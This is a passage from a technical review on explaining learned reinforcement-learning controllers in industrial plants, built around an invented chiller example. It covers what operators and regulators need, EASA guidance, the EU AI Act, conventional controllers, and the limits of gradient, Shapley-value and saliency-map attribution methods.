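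Suppose the policy then takes over and starts the second chiller at eleven in the morning, with the load at only 500 kW. This looks like waste to the operator, but the early start cools the building before electricity gets expensive at two. An explanation that names the low electricity price as the most important input would be true, but it wouldn't tell the operator what should happen next or when to conclude that something has gone wrong. A method meets the demand to explain a longer-term aim if the operator can use it to predict roughly what the policy will do over the next few hours and what the result will be. The word "intent", which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues put in quotation marks at one point, is shorthand here, since the network contains no written plan.

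Insight into failures can help predict them, whereas tracing an error explains one that has already happened, though Dulac-Arnold and colleagues don't spell out this difference. To predict failures, the control engineer wants to know the conditions in which the policy does badly, such as a frozen temperature sensor, a load higher than any in the logs, or a day with one chiller out for maintenance. A method succeeds if it identifies such conditions before they occur at the plant.

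Suppose someone wants to know why the water reached 11 °C one Saturday. The cause could be a frozen sensor, a gap in the training logs, a badly weighted reward, a worn pump, or an operator who overruled the policy. Several of these lie outside the network, so a method that examines only the network could miss them. Such errors also tend to develop over many steps, and few existing methods explain sequences of actions.

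### Why explainability had no formula

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues could study most of the obstacles by altering a simulated task and measuring the effect. They could not do this for explainability, as they acknowledged in 2019, because a simulated robot walks the same way whether or not anyone understands it. Their table of measures has a formula or a standard statistic for safety, robustness and the other obstacles it covers, but only "User Evals" for explainability.

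Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had in mind an A/B experiment, in which researchers show different explanations to different groups and compare how well each group understands the policy's goal. They suggested recruiting participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Such experiments are cheap and repeatable, but few crowdworkers have experience running equipment such as a chiller, and this experiment would test only whether people understand the goal. In their larger study, they wrote that judging explainability objectively "is not trivial" and left it to a future version of their software.

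Researchers can calculate an explanation's fidelity, but that measure doesn't account for the person using the explanation. A score for understanding depends on the person and the task as well as the explanation, so an explanation that works for a control engineer may fail with a new operator on the night shift.

*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European research project EXPLAIN, includes an established questionnaire in which people rate nine statements on a five-point scale. One of the statements is that they understand how the software works. Questionnaires like this produce a number, but someone can agree with all nine statements and still be wrong about what the software will do.

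Both papers on the nine obstacles name methods that might help explain a policy, without testing any of them. The 2019 paper mentions policies written as programs, general techniques for probing neural networks, and simulated futures from a learned model of the system. The larger study instead suggests a symbolic planning language and the use of options, which are reusable multi-step actions such as "pre-cool the building".

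### Who needs to know, and how soon

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues illustrate their challenges with three imagined applications, and explainability comes up in two of them. Doctors who work with a treatment policy need to know its long-term goals to choose a strategy. A recommender system's choices should be understandable because they affect its users' experience. Unlike a doctor, who can reject the policy's advice, a user may not even know that a policy chose the song. The study doesn't mention explainability for the third application, a robot arm, although robot arms also have owners and can cause damage.

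Each person involved with a plant can have a different question about the same event. The table uses the early start of the second chiller in the invented plant as an example, and its times are approximate.

| Recipient | Question about the early start | What would answer it | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift operator | Should I stop it? | Its purpose, the expected result, and a sign that it is going wrong | Minutes |
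| Control engineer | Does it happen on the right days? | The conditions that lead to it, over many days | Days |
| Owner | Is the saving worth the wear? | Energy, wear and comfort, each reported separately | Weeks |
| Incident investigator | Did it contribute to the compressor's failure? | A timed record of readings, actions and overrides, and the network that was in use | Weeks or months, afterwards |
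| Regulator | Could it happen when it would be dangerous? | Documented limits, and tests in abnormal conditions | Months, mostly before approval |

The best evidence here on what operators want comes from the EXPLAIN Project. Between 2022 and 2025, its fifteen partners in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden worked on eight industrial cases in settings such as power stations, pulp mills and mineral processing. They studied how people worked, and they built displays and tried them out with the intended users.

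They found that operators think in terms of causes, while the usual rankings of important inputs often reflect correlations. Causes are hard to see in a pulp mill, where the effect of a change can take several hours to appear. The project recommends showing how uncertain a prediction is, although some participants had trouble with the band that displayed the uncertainty. Operators liked comparisons with similar past situations, especially when the display linked them to logbook entries that suggested a solution, but one design laid the old trends over the current ones, which could confuse people. The power-plant operators rated a ranking of inputs as the most helpful feature of their display because they could use it to decide where to send a colleague to look for the fault.

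The systems in these cases made forecasts, detected anomalies or inspected images, and none was a learned controller. The power-plant operators insisted that the AI should only raise alerts and leave the judgement to them. A policy that starts chillers by itself does what they objected to, so they might want more from its explanations than from those of an alarm.

A controller also makes far more decisions to explain. The hypothetical policy makes one every five minutes, or 288 a day, and no operator will read 288 explanations. The power-plant operators preferred a display that they could open on demand. That would spare them from reading every explanation, but they would have to notice something odd before opening it, so they would not check a harmful action that looked routine.

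### Explanations in the cockpit and after the accident

Aviation regulators have set out in more detail who needs which kind of explanation. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for companies seeking approval to use machine learning in areas such as aircraft and air traffic control. The guidance divides explainability into two kinds. Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who want to know in detail how the system works. Operational explainability is for pilots, air traffic controllers and other users, who need explanations suited to their task.

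How much explanation the user needs depends on who makes the decisions. If a system only improves the information on a display, EASA sees no need for special explanations. Users need them once the system recommends a choice, and still need them when it acts under supervision or acts alone while someone stands by to override it. If nobody supervises the system, there is no user to explain anything to, but engineers and investigators still need explanations. By this logic, a fully automated cooling plant would still need explanations, and more responsibility would fall on the people who approve the policy beforehand and study its failures afterwards.

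EASA ties the timing of an explanation to the consequences of the action. If a system is about to lower the landing gear, which changes how the aircraft performs, the crew should know beforehand. In an emergency, an explanation may be useful only later because nobody has time to take it in. Training can also provide some of the explanation, so that users can work out many of the reasons themselves. At the cooling plant, starting a chiller would warrant advance notice, but changing the water temperature by 0.1 °C would not.

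EASA suggests that an explanation include the goal of the action, the trade-offs behind it, and the sources of the data. A message at the invented plant might read: "Starting chiller 2 to cool the building before the price rises at 14:00. This adds one compressor start." A new operator might want more detail than an experienced one in a hurry. EASA does not expect every explanation to increase trust, since one that reveals a malfunction won't.

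EASA also asks companies to make sure that explanations are valid. It describes how a company might meet the objectives for clarity, relevance, detail and timing, but not for validity. The chiller message could therefore be clear, relevant and prompt but still give the wrong reason, and an inspector would have no agreed way to find out.

EASA relies on records to trace errors. Investigators should be able to reconstruct the system's inputs and outputs in order, spot unexpected behaviour, and identify when cooperation between the person and the system broke down. This may require recordings of what people said and did at their workstations. A cooling plant could keep similar records of its readings, commands, alarms and overrides. Engineers could see from these records that the policy started the chiller, but to investigate why, they would also need the exact version of the network that was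 running. They could then feed it the old readings, alter them one at a time, and see which changes led to a different action.

The 2024 guidance did not cover reinforcement learning. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of the next issue, which covers both reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) suggested questions for regulators to ask, such as what the system should not be used for, whether the tests cover abnormal conditions, and whether the role expected of the human is realistic. These questions are about how the whole system behaves, including the people in it, rather than about single actions.

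### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, imposes some duties of this kind on systems it classes as high-risk. In the 2024 text, these include safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A policy that reduces an office building's energy bill would probably not be high-risk, but one that keeps a district heating network within safe pressure limits could be. A 2026 amendment clarified some points of scope, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, so an owner whose system is near the boundary should check the amended text.

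Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The supplier's instructions must describe the system's limitations and any features that help explain its output. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, guard against relying on it too much, overrule it, and stop it.

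The EXPLAIN Project describes these articles as specific requirements for explainability, which goes further than their wording, since neither demands a reason for each action. The articles also fit a controller awkwardly, because a command such as "start chiller 2" needs no interpretation, while the reason for it puzzles the operator. The text leaves room for two views. A supplier could argue that clear instructions, a warning when readings leave the tested range, and a stop button are enough. But an operator can hardly judge whether to overrule an unexpected action without knowing its purpose, so effective oversight may require explanations of at least some individual actions.

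Article 86 of the Act grants a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but only to people significantly affected by them, and it expressly excludes critical infrastructure. For a plant, the Act helps most clearly with two of the four demands. The instructions on limitations give some insight into failure cases, and the automatic logs that Article 12 requires help with tracing errors. None of these articles specifically requires an account of a policy's longer-term aim.

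Articles 12 to 14 do not apply yet. The amendment that postponed the high-risk rules took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that should turn the legal wording into concrete procedures. Aviation is to have its own detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA proposed in November 2025 in response to the part of the Act that contains Articles 12 to 14.

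## Why is a learned policy harder to explain than a classifier or a conventional controller?

A neural network that classifies a chiller's vibration as normal or faulty is opaque, and *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a policy network is opaque for the same basic reason. Engineers can therefore apply explanation methods made for classifiers to a single choice of action. But a policy acts repeatedly on a plant that responds, which creates problems that a classifier doesn't have. In *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022), Krajna, Brcic and colleagues attribute the small number of papers on explaining RL to three of these problems: rewards arrive late, it is hard to work out which earlier action led to them, and the data points depend on one another.

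### Reasons that lie in the future

When the vibration network reports a fault, a list of the readings that mattered is close to a full explanation. A classifier treats each input separately, so an explanation only has to identify the parts of the input or the processing that produced the label, according to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021). Such a list is not enough for a policy. Feature attribution, which scores each input by how much it contributed to the output, may reveal which features influenced a policy network's action, but not how the action serves the long-term objective or how the policy would deal with the consequences, according to *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026).

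Suppose a policy controlling two chillers starts the second one at noon, and an attribution method ranks outdoor temperature and cooling load as the most influential inputs. Starting it may help because it cools the building before electricity gets expensive at two, or because two half-loaded chillers use less power than one at full load. The ranking is consistent with both reasons, but the operator should expect the second chiller to stop at two if the reason is the electricity price, and to run until the load falls if the reason is efficiency.

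The earlier Q-values of −45 for starting and −55 for waiting show how much the reason for an action can depend on the future. If starting incurs a penalty of 3 in the first five minutes and waiting incurs a penalty of 1, the discounted later penalties are 42 and 54. The whole case for starting then depends on events that haven't happened yet.

Sequences also help with explanation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* notes that a chain of transitions, unlike a single classification, can support causal explanations that extend over time. The operator can compare what an action leads to with what the explanation predicted.

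### The answer without the working

An engineer deciding whether to start the chiller early would compare two forecasts of the afternoon and could show them to a colleague. Training makes a similar comparison indirectly, by adjusting the network's weights over thousands of simulated or logged afternoons. The finished network maps readings to an action without producing either forecast. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the "why" of a decision is lost as the policy converges. At most, the network outputs a preference for one action or a higher value for it. Delayed rewards add to the difficulty because an important action, such as the early start, may bring no immediate reward.

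Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found plans inside a trained network that had no explicit model of its environment. Sequeira and Gervasio also write that a trained agent does not explicitly reason about its future, but this finding suggests that is too strong as a general claim. The network played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The researchers guessed that the network might represent, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict these directions. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board. The researchers could also steer the player's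 behaviour by altering the internal plans.

An engineer can't count on finding the same thing in a chiller policy. The Sokoban network has a memory, performs three rounds of computation before each move, and has an internal layout that matches the squares of the board. Even there, the researchers had to guess which concepts to look for. A small network that maps fifty plant readings to an action may contain no forecast, and if it does contain one, someone has to find it and check that it affects the actions.

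### One number for several aims

Unlike a fault label, an action can be right under one set of priorities and wrong under another, and a single Q-value doesn't show which priorities favoured it. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of asking why a robot destroyed a vase instead of swerving. With a single value function, the answer might be that swerving would have reduced the value by 3.451. Separate estimates for each objective might show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner could then dispute the 0.5% estimate, or accept it and still prefer to save the vase.

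The gap of 10 at the cooling plant is just as uninformative. It might be 13 for saving electricity minus 3 for compressor wear, or 12 for keeping the water cool minus 2 for extra electricity. An operator who knows that the building will be empty all afternoon has good reason to overrule the policy in the second case but not the first.

Showing the operator the reward weights would help only partly. Hayes and colleagues note that results may not change linearly with the weights, so doubling the weight on power output might not double the output. Wind farm operators often use their expertise to judge how much power is worth a given amount of strain on the turbines, but how control actions affect strain and future costs is still poorly understood. In other systems, engineers choose the weights and so decide trade-offs that should be left to others, such as the government responsible for a reservoir.

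### Mistakes that change what comes next

A policy's mistake changes the plant and therefore the next set of readings, whereas the vibration network can mislabel one reading without affecting the next. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) describe how errors can compound when a policy that learned by imitating recorded actions reaches states that its training data doesn't contain.

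Suppose the chiller policy leaves the building slightly too warm on Monday night. The walls store the heat, and on Tuesday morning the load is higher than the logs show for that hour. The policy handles this unfamiliar state badly, and by Wednesday the water is too warm. An accurate explanation of Wednesday's action could still miss the cause, which is Monday's decisions.

A low error rate offers less protection for a policy than for a classifier. A policy that makes 288 decisions a day and errs in 1% of them makes about three mistakes daily. If the mistakes were independent, only about one day in eighteen would be free of them, but one mistake can lead to states where another is more likely. Testing an explanation on a random sample of logged states therefore misses some of the states where the explanation matters most.

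### What conventional controllers reveal

Conventional controllers also act in sequence, but engineers can usually read more from them.

| Controller | What an engineer can read | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| PID loop | How much of the command comes from the present error, past errors and the rate of change | Why the settings have their values, and whether they keep the plant within its limits |
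| Rule-based sequence | The condition that triggered this step, and the step that follows | Why an expert chose that threshold |
| Model predictive control | The forecast, the planned actions, the costs and the limits | How many interacting limits produced this plan |
| Neural policy | The action, sometimes with a probability or Q-value | The expected future, and the part each aim and limit played |

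Most controllers in the chemical industry are proportional-integral-derivative (PID) loops, according to Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*. Such a loop computes its command as

u = u₀ + K_P e + K_I Σ e Δt + K_D ė

where u₀ is the normal command, e is the difference between the measured value and its target, ė is how fast that difference is changing, and the K's are settings that an expert tunes. Take a valve that is normally 40% open and controls water that is 1 °C too warm. With K_P at 5, the present error adds 5 percentage points. If the water has been that warm for ten minutes and K_I is 0.3 per minute, past errors add 3 more. With K_D at zero, as in most chemical plants, the valve opens to 48%, and an engineer can account for every point.

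A rule-based sequence is also readable, because it states each step and the condition for moving to the next. Brandner and Lucia give a recipe for filling and emptying a tank: start the pump, wait until the level reaches a set value, stop the pump and wait, open the outlet, and wait until the level falls. At the cooling plant, a rule might start the second chiller when the load stays above 720 kW for fifteen minutes, so the operator knows why it started and what to expect next.

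Model predictive control (MPC) comes closest to a learned policy in what it can do. At every step it solves an optimisation problem over the next N steps:

minimise F(x_N) + Σ ℓ(xₖ, uₖ), subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) and g(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ 0

Here x is the state of the plant, u the action, ℓ the cost of each step, F the cost of the final state, f a model of the plant, and g the limits. The controller carries out the first action, then solves the problem again with new measurements. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) describes a greenhouse with an upper limit of 25 °C. The controller starts cooling at 22 °C because its forecast reaches 28 °C three steps later. An engineer can see that forecast, and can solve the problem again without the cooling to check that the temperature would exceed the limit. A learned policy might also start cooling at 22 °C, but an ordinary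 policy network has no such forecast to inspect. Brandner and Lucia likewise criticize standard RL because the action gives no information about future decisions.

### How transparent are they in practice?

These controllers get harder to read as they grow. Forty yes-or-no conditions have about 1.1 trillion combinations, so even if every rule in a building's control program is plain, nobody can read through all the situations in which two rules might conflict. PID loops also interact. In cascade control, for instance, a slow loop for reactor temperature sets the target of a faster loop for the cooling jacket, so either loop may cause a strange valve position.

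Optimisers have the same problem. Many refineries use a linear program to choose the most economical targets for the plant, and then MPC to reach them. Siang and O'Connor (2025) write in *Explainable LP-MPC* that these programs are hard to explain even though all their equations can be inspected. An industrial program may have tens to hundreds of variables, and a slight change to one limit can change the whole strategy. Staff then search large tables to find out why the program is cutting the feed rate, and operators who get no satisfactory answer may turn the controller off.

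Siang and O'Connor offer a method for tracing such decisions. The method uses a limit's shadow price, which is the change in total cost if the limit moved by one unit. In a small example with two adjustable inputs, it splits one limit's shadow price of about −56 into −81 from one input and +25 from the other. Even in a problem this small, the total alone doesn't show that the two inputs have opposing effects.

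Results from Naagarajan and colleagues suggest that full access to an optimiser doesn't make its actions easy to explain. Their system builds explanations from the controller's active limits, a map of the physical relationships and patterns in past data. On the greenhouse, its explanations scored 0.478 for agreement with human-written ones, against 0.311 for LIME, an attribution method designed for classifiers. Two to three days of tuning for a particular plant raised the score to about 0.88. The scores depend partly on similar wording, so 0.478 doesn't mean that fewer than half of the explanations were right. But experts rated their accuracy at only 3.29 out of 5.

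An explanation can also describe the controller's forecast accurately and still be wrong about the plant. *ExAMPC* (2025) describes linear MPC as inherently explainable but notes that it becomes less clear when the real system is more complicated than the controller's model.

Conventional control isn't always easy to understand, but engineers can examine its equations, limits and forecasts. The method of Naagarajan and colleagues needs the optimisation problem and its constraints. They leave its use on model-free RL, which has no explicit model of the plant, to future work. Owners who want MPC because it is easier to inspect can't always use it. Brandner and Lucia report that detailed models of chemical processes are often too slow to optimise in real time, which is one reason plants still rely on recipes tuned by hand.

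### How the other obstacles make explanation harder

Because of hidden wear, the same readings can require different actions. At a load of 650 kW, one chiller may be enough if its tubes are clean, but a second may be needed if they are scaled. A policy with memory can respond differently to the two cases, but the explanation must then refer to earlier readings that may no longer be on the operator's screen.

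In one experiment, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues changed physical properties of the simulated bodies after training, such as the length of the pole on the cart. In many cases the policy failed completely. The network hadn't changed, so a faithful explanation of how it maps readings to actions would still have been accurate, but any prediction that the policy would succeed would have been wrong. Baier and colleagues list events that a system's model did not capture as one of the open problems for explanation.

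Delays separate an action from its effect. With a fifteen-minute lag in the pipes, an operator who sees the temperature jump at 14:10 needs to look at the command from 13:55, not the latest one. The usual remedy, feeding recent actions back into the policy, complicates attribution. The most important input may correctly be identified as the policy's own previous command, but this leaves the reason for that command unexplained.

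When logs cover little beyond normal operation, engineers can't use them to test an explanation under other conditions. Gross and colleagues trained several networks on the same recorded actions, starting each from different random weights. They then used a model checker, a program that works through all the states a policy can reach, to find networks that behaved identically. The ranking of important inputs differed among some of these networks. When the environment changed, combining such policies worked better than relying on one, so they must no longer have all acted alike. At the cooling plant, one network might rely on the load and another on the outdoor temperature. If the two readings always rose together in the logs, an engineer couldn't tell from the logs which network would fail on a cool day with a crowded building. The engineer would also need an exact model of the plant to repeat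 the model checker's test on it.

When a controller acts at short intervals, operators don't have time to read an explanation of each decision. The chiller policy already makes more decisions than an operator can follow, and a pump controller that acts every second makes 86,400 a day. For the pump, people can use explanations only before deployment, after an incident, or as summaries of many decisions.

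Retraining can make an explanation out of date even if performance stays the same. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often the highest-valued action changed while networks learned to play Atari games. In a typical run, a single update changed it in about 10% of states. When they asked more than fifty practitioners how many updates that much change would take, the median guess was 1,000. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, a single update still changed the highest-valued action in about 5% of states.

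These figures come from value-based training on games, and they may not hold for a plant. Churn was also lower with an algorithm that widens the gaps between action values, so near-ties between actions probably account for part of it. But *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes unexpected changes in a network's outputs even for states outside the batch it has just trained on. A chiller policy that retrains on July's records might therefore act differently in January. Before installing a new version, engineers can run old readings through both networks and list the states in which the action differs. Even where the action is the same, the explanation may need replacing, because the new network can base that action on different inputs.

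## Can we tell which sensor readings led to an action?

A retrained chiller policy may take the same action as before but base it on different readings. The usual tool for detecting this is feature attribution, which scores each input's contribution to the action. The three main ways to study an input's influence are changing inputs by hand, calculating gradients, and dividing credit among the inputs with a formula from game theory. All three work on a policy after training.

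### Changing inputs by hand

The simplest test is to feed the network an invented state, change one reading, and see how the action changes. For example, an engineer could raise the cooling load from 300 to 1,000 kW in small steps while holding everything else constant, and record the probability of starting the second chiller. If the probability jumps near 720 kW, the policy has a threshold there. Repeating the sweep at another outdoor temperature shows whether the threshold moves.

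This test doesn't require a theory of what the network is doing, because it only records the output for a given input. For this reason, *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), which compares explanation tools on policies for an open-world game, treats edited states as inherently faithful and attribution scores as useful evidence that may be noisy. However, testing combinations of readings takes a lot of work, since fifty readings form 1,225 pairs, and the results cover only the combinations that someone tried.

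### Gradients

A gradient measures how much the output changes when an input changes very slightly. To rank the inputs, researchers average the size of this change over N states:

G_j = (1/N) Σᵢ |∂π(sᵢ)/∂s_j|

Here π(sᵢ) is the policy's output in state sᵢ, such as the probability of starting the chiller, and s_j is input j. One backward pass through the network can compute the derivatives for all fifty readings. The inputs need a common scale because a change of 1 kW is not comparable to a change of 1 °C. Researchers call a picture or chart of these scores a saliency map.

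An input can matter a lot and still have a tiny gradient. Suppose the probability of a start follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + exp(−(L − 720)/20)), where L is the load in kilowatts. At 720 kW, one more kilowatt adds about 1.25 percentage points. At 900 kW, the probability is above 99.9% and the gradient is about 2,000 times smaller, even though the high load is the whole reason for the start. Averaging over many states reduces this problem, but the average uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a higher reading makes a start more or less likely.

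### Shapley values

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the result of a joint effort among the participants. When researchers apply it to a policy, the participants are the inputs and the result is the probability of the action:

φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every subset C of the n inputs that excludes input i, and v(C) is the probability of the action when the policy has only the inputs in C. The second bracket is the change in that probability when input i is added to C. The first bracket weights the subsets so that the total is the average change over every possible order of revealing the inputs.

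Suppose the hypothetical chiller policy has two inputs, a demand forecast and the outdoor temperature. The probability of starting the second chiller is 0.2 with neither input known, 0.6 with the forecast alone, 0.3 with the temperature alone, and 0.9 with both.

| Order of revealing | Forecast adds | Temperature adds |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast first | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Temperature first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
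| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The two values add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9. Alone, the inputs would add only 0.4 and 0.1. The other 0.2 appears only when the policy has both inputs, and the formula splits it equally between them. Half of the temperature's credit therefore depends on the forecast, but an operator couldn't tell that from the final scores alone.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, justify this formula as the only division that meets four conditions: the credits add up to the total, inputs with equal effects get equal credit, inputs with no effect get none, and credits combine in proportion when two policies are mixed. These conditions guarantee a fair division of the numbers v(C), but they don't determine how to calculate those numbers. A network with two inputs always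 needs both, so the 0.3 for "temperature alone" depends on what the analyst puts in place of the forecast. SHAP, a widely used software package, substitutes values from a background set of states.

### A compressed-air system

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, used all three techniques on a policy that controls the compressors in a tool factory. The plant has two variable-speed compressors and one fixed-speed compressor, each rated at 30 kW. The policy observes the air pressure, the current output of each compressor, and a forecast of demand 5 to 25 seconds ahead. Its reward penalises electricity costs, excess pressure and frequent switching. Bezold and colleagues trained the policy in a simulator set up with measurements from the factory.

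They first changed the inputs by hand, holding the pressure at each of five values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar, three of them above the system's limit of 8 bar, and varying the forecast from zero to far more than the compressors could supply. At the lower pressures, compressor output rose with the forecast. It rose smoothly with one compressor and in jumps with three, as expected if the policy brings in extra compressors one at a time.

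Next they averaged the gradients over 800 random states. Pressure had the largest score in every configuration, and the first forecast value generally came second. Finally, they used SHAP on 120 states, with 1,024 others as the background. Pressure and the first forecast value again had the largest scores in most configurations. Low pressure or a high forecast raised the output, while high pressure lowered it.

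These results are good evidence that the policy responds sensibly to pressure and demand. The hand-made sweep is the most convincing evidence because raising only the forecast raised the output. The scores are less informative about individual machines. Bezold and colleagues added up the outputs of all the compressors before attributing them, so a reading that shifts work from one compressor to another without changing the total would receive no attribution. An operator who wants to know why the fixed-speed machine started instead of another would need a separate analysis of that machine's output.

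In one configuration, with three compressors and three forecast values, SHAP ranked one compressor's current output above the first forecast value, and the gradients ranked it below. The same compressor reading ranked first, even ahead of pressure, in a policy that had completed only five training iterations. Bezold and colleagues conclude that attributions are informative only once a policy performs reasonably well. But an engineer who didn't know that training had gone badly could take such an odd ranking as a useful warning.

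In a simulation based on one representative day of factory data, the policy used about 4% less energy than the installed controller, mainly by keeping the average pressure lower. It never ran the real compressors. The heating network policy lost nearly all of its simulated advantage on the real plant, so this result is only a reason to try a live test.

### An aircraft and a no-fly zone

Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) studied a much smaller problem in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*. A single simulated aircraft crosses a square 40 nautical miles wide, with a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step the policy turns 5 degrees left, turns 5 degrees right, or goes straight. Its network has six inputs: the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance from the target, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre.

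For each step of a sample flight, Mehmeti and colleagues calculated the gradient of the highest Q-value with respect to each input. The zone's coordinates scored highest as the aircraft passed the zone, and the target scored highest on the final approach. They interpret this as a shift in priority from safety to reaching the goal.

The set-up gives little support for that interpretation. The zone never moved, so the network could not learn how a different position should affect its actions, and its response to a small change in those coordinates is largely arbitrary. Moving the zone and retraining would have been a better test. Mehmeti and colleagues present the map as a preliminary step and plan to add reward decomposition, which splits the expected return into named parts. They do not report that any air traffic controllers took part, so the study has no evidence on whether the charts would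 help controllers.

### Explaining an action, a value or a result

Another problem with the aircraft study is that the gradient of the highest Q-value explains a value estimate rather than the decision to turn. The chiller policy, for example, has Q-values of −45 for starting the second machine and −55 for waiting. If a hotter day lowered both by 20, to −65 and −75, temperature would have a large effect on the value estimate, but the gap between the actions would still be 10. A chart that showed temperature as the top input would be correct about the predicted costs but misleading about the choice.

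Beechey and colleagues separate three things that an attribution can explain: behaviour, which is the probability of an action; prediction, which is an estimate of the return; and outcome, which is the return the policy actually achieves. An input gets credit for the outcome only if hiding it in the current state would change that return. To calculate this, they let the policy act on partial information in that state and on full information everywhere else.

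Noughts and crosses shows the difference. A perfect player always draws against a perfect opponent, so the predicted result is the same in every position and no square gets any credit for the prediction. But when the opponent has two marks in a row and the player must block the third square, a player that couldn't see those marks might fail to block and lose, so the two marks get the most credit for the outcome. Several earlier studies applied SHAP to the value estimate, and Beechey and colleagues warn that the resulting scores can mislead when read as explanations of behaviour.

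An input can also affect behaviour without affecting the outcome. In another of their examples, a car follows road signs and turns right at a junction where both roads to the destination are equally long. The turn is attributed to the sign's direction, but the outcome is not. An owner who wants to know which sensors are worth maintaining needs an explanation of the outcome, because a sensor can change the policy's actions without changing the energy bill.

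Even the outcome version covers only one state at a time. Averaging the behaviour scores over all the states a policy visits doesn't give a general ranking of the inputs. Beechey and colleagues prove that, with their preferred way of hiding inputs, the positive and negative contributions cancel, so the average is exactly zero for every input.

### Sensors that move together

Their preferred way of hiding an input is one of two common choices, and the choice matters when readings are correlated, as they usually are at a plant. Suppose half the days are hot with a high demand forecast and half are cool with a low one. The policy starts the second chiller whenever the forecast is high and ignores the temperature completely. On a hot day, the two methods give these results:

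| How the analyst fills in a hidden input | Neither known | Forecast only | Temperature only | Both | Credit to forecast | Credit to temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values that occur together with the known reading (conditional) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Values from any day (marginal) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The conditional version gives temperature half the credit because the forecast can be inferred from it. The marginal version gives it none, which matches how this policy works, but also feeds the network hot days with low forecasts, which never occur. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that some such combinations of real sensor readings may be physically impossible. A network's output for such a state may be meaningless.

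Researchers disagree about whether to use the marginal or the conditional version. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal version on causal grounds, because dropping an input is an intervention and should not carry information about the others. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland favour the conditional version for risk management, since the marginal version can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated inputs. Beechey and colleagues also favour the conditional version, arguing that neural networks tend to use every input to some degree, so a guarantee of zero credit for unused inputs is of little practical use. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) identifies serious problems with both versions. The conditional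 version needs an extra model of how the inputs are related, and the marginal version relies on inputs unlike the training data.

For a plant, the choice should depend on what the engineer wants to know. To find out what happens if the temperature sensor freezes, the engineer needs the marginal version or a direct test, because a frozen sensor produces mismatched readings that don't occur on normal days. The conditional version is better for finding out whether the policy's actions are tied to some quantity, directly or through other sensors. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that the conditional version can reveal hidden dependencies, although the marginal version is much simpler to estimate. If a chart doesn't name its method, readers can't tell which version it shows.

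### From a saliency map to a reason

Even when a score is accurate, a person still has to work out why the input mattered. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers had done this in 11 papers on deep RL, and found 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of these proposed an explanation of the policy's behaviour, but only three came with a further experiment to test it.

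Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations on policies they had trained to play Atari games. They used a version of the games that let them change the situation itself, for example by moving a wall, instead of just blurring pixels.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The map lit up around a gap in the wall, which suggested that the policy had learned to aim at gaps. If so, the bright area should have followed the gap when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead, it faded when they moved the bricks left and brightened when they moved them right, so the brightness depended on the location as well as the gap.

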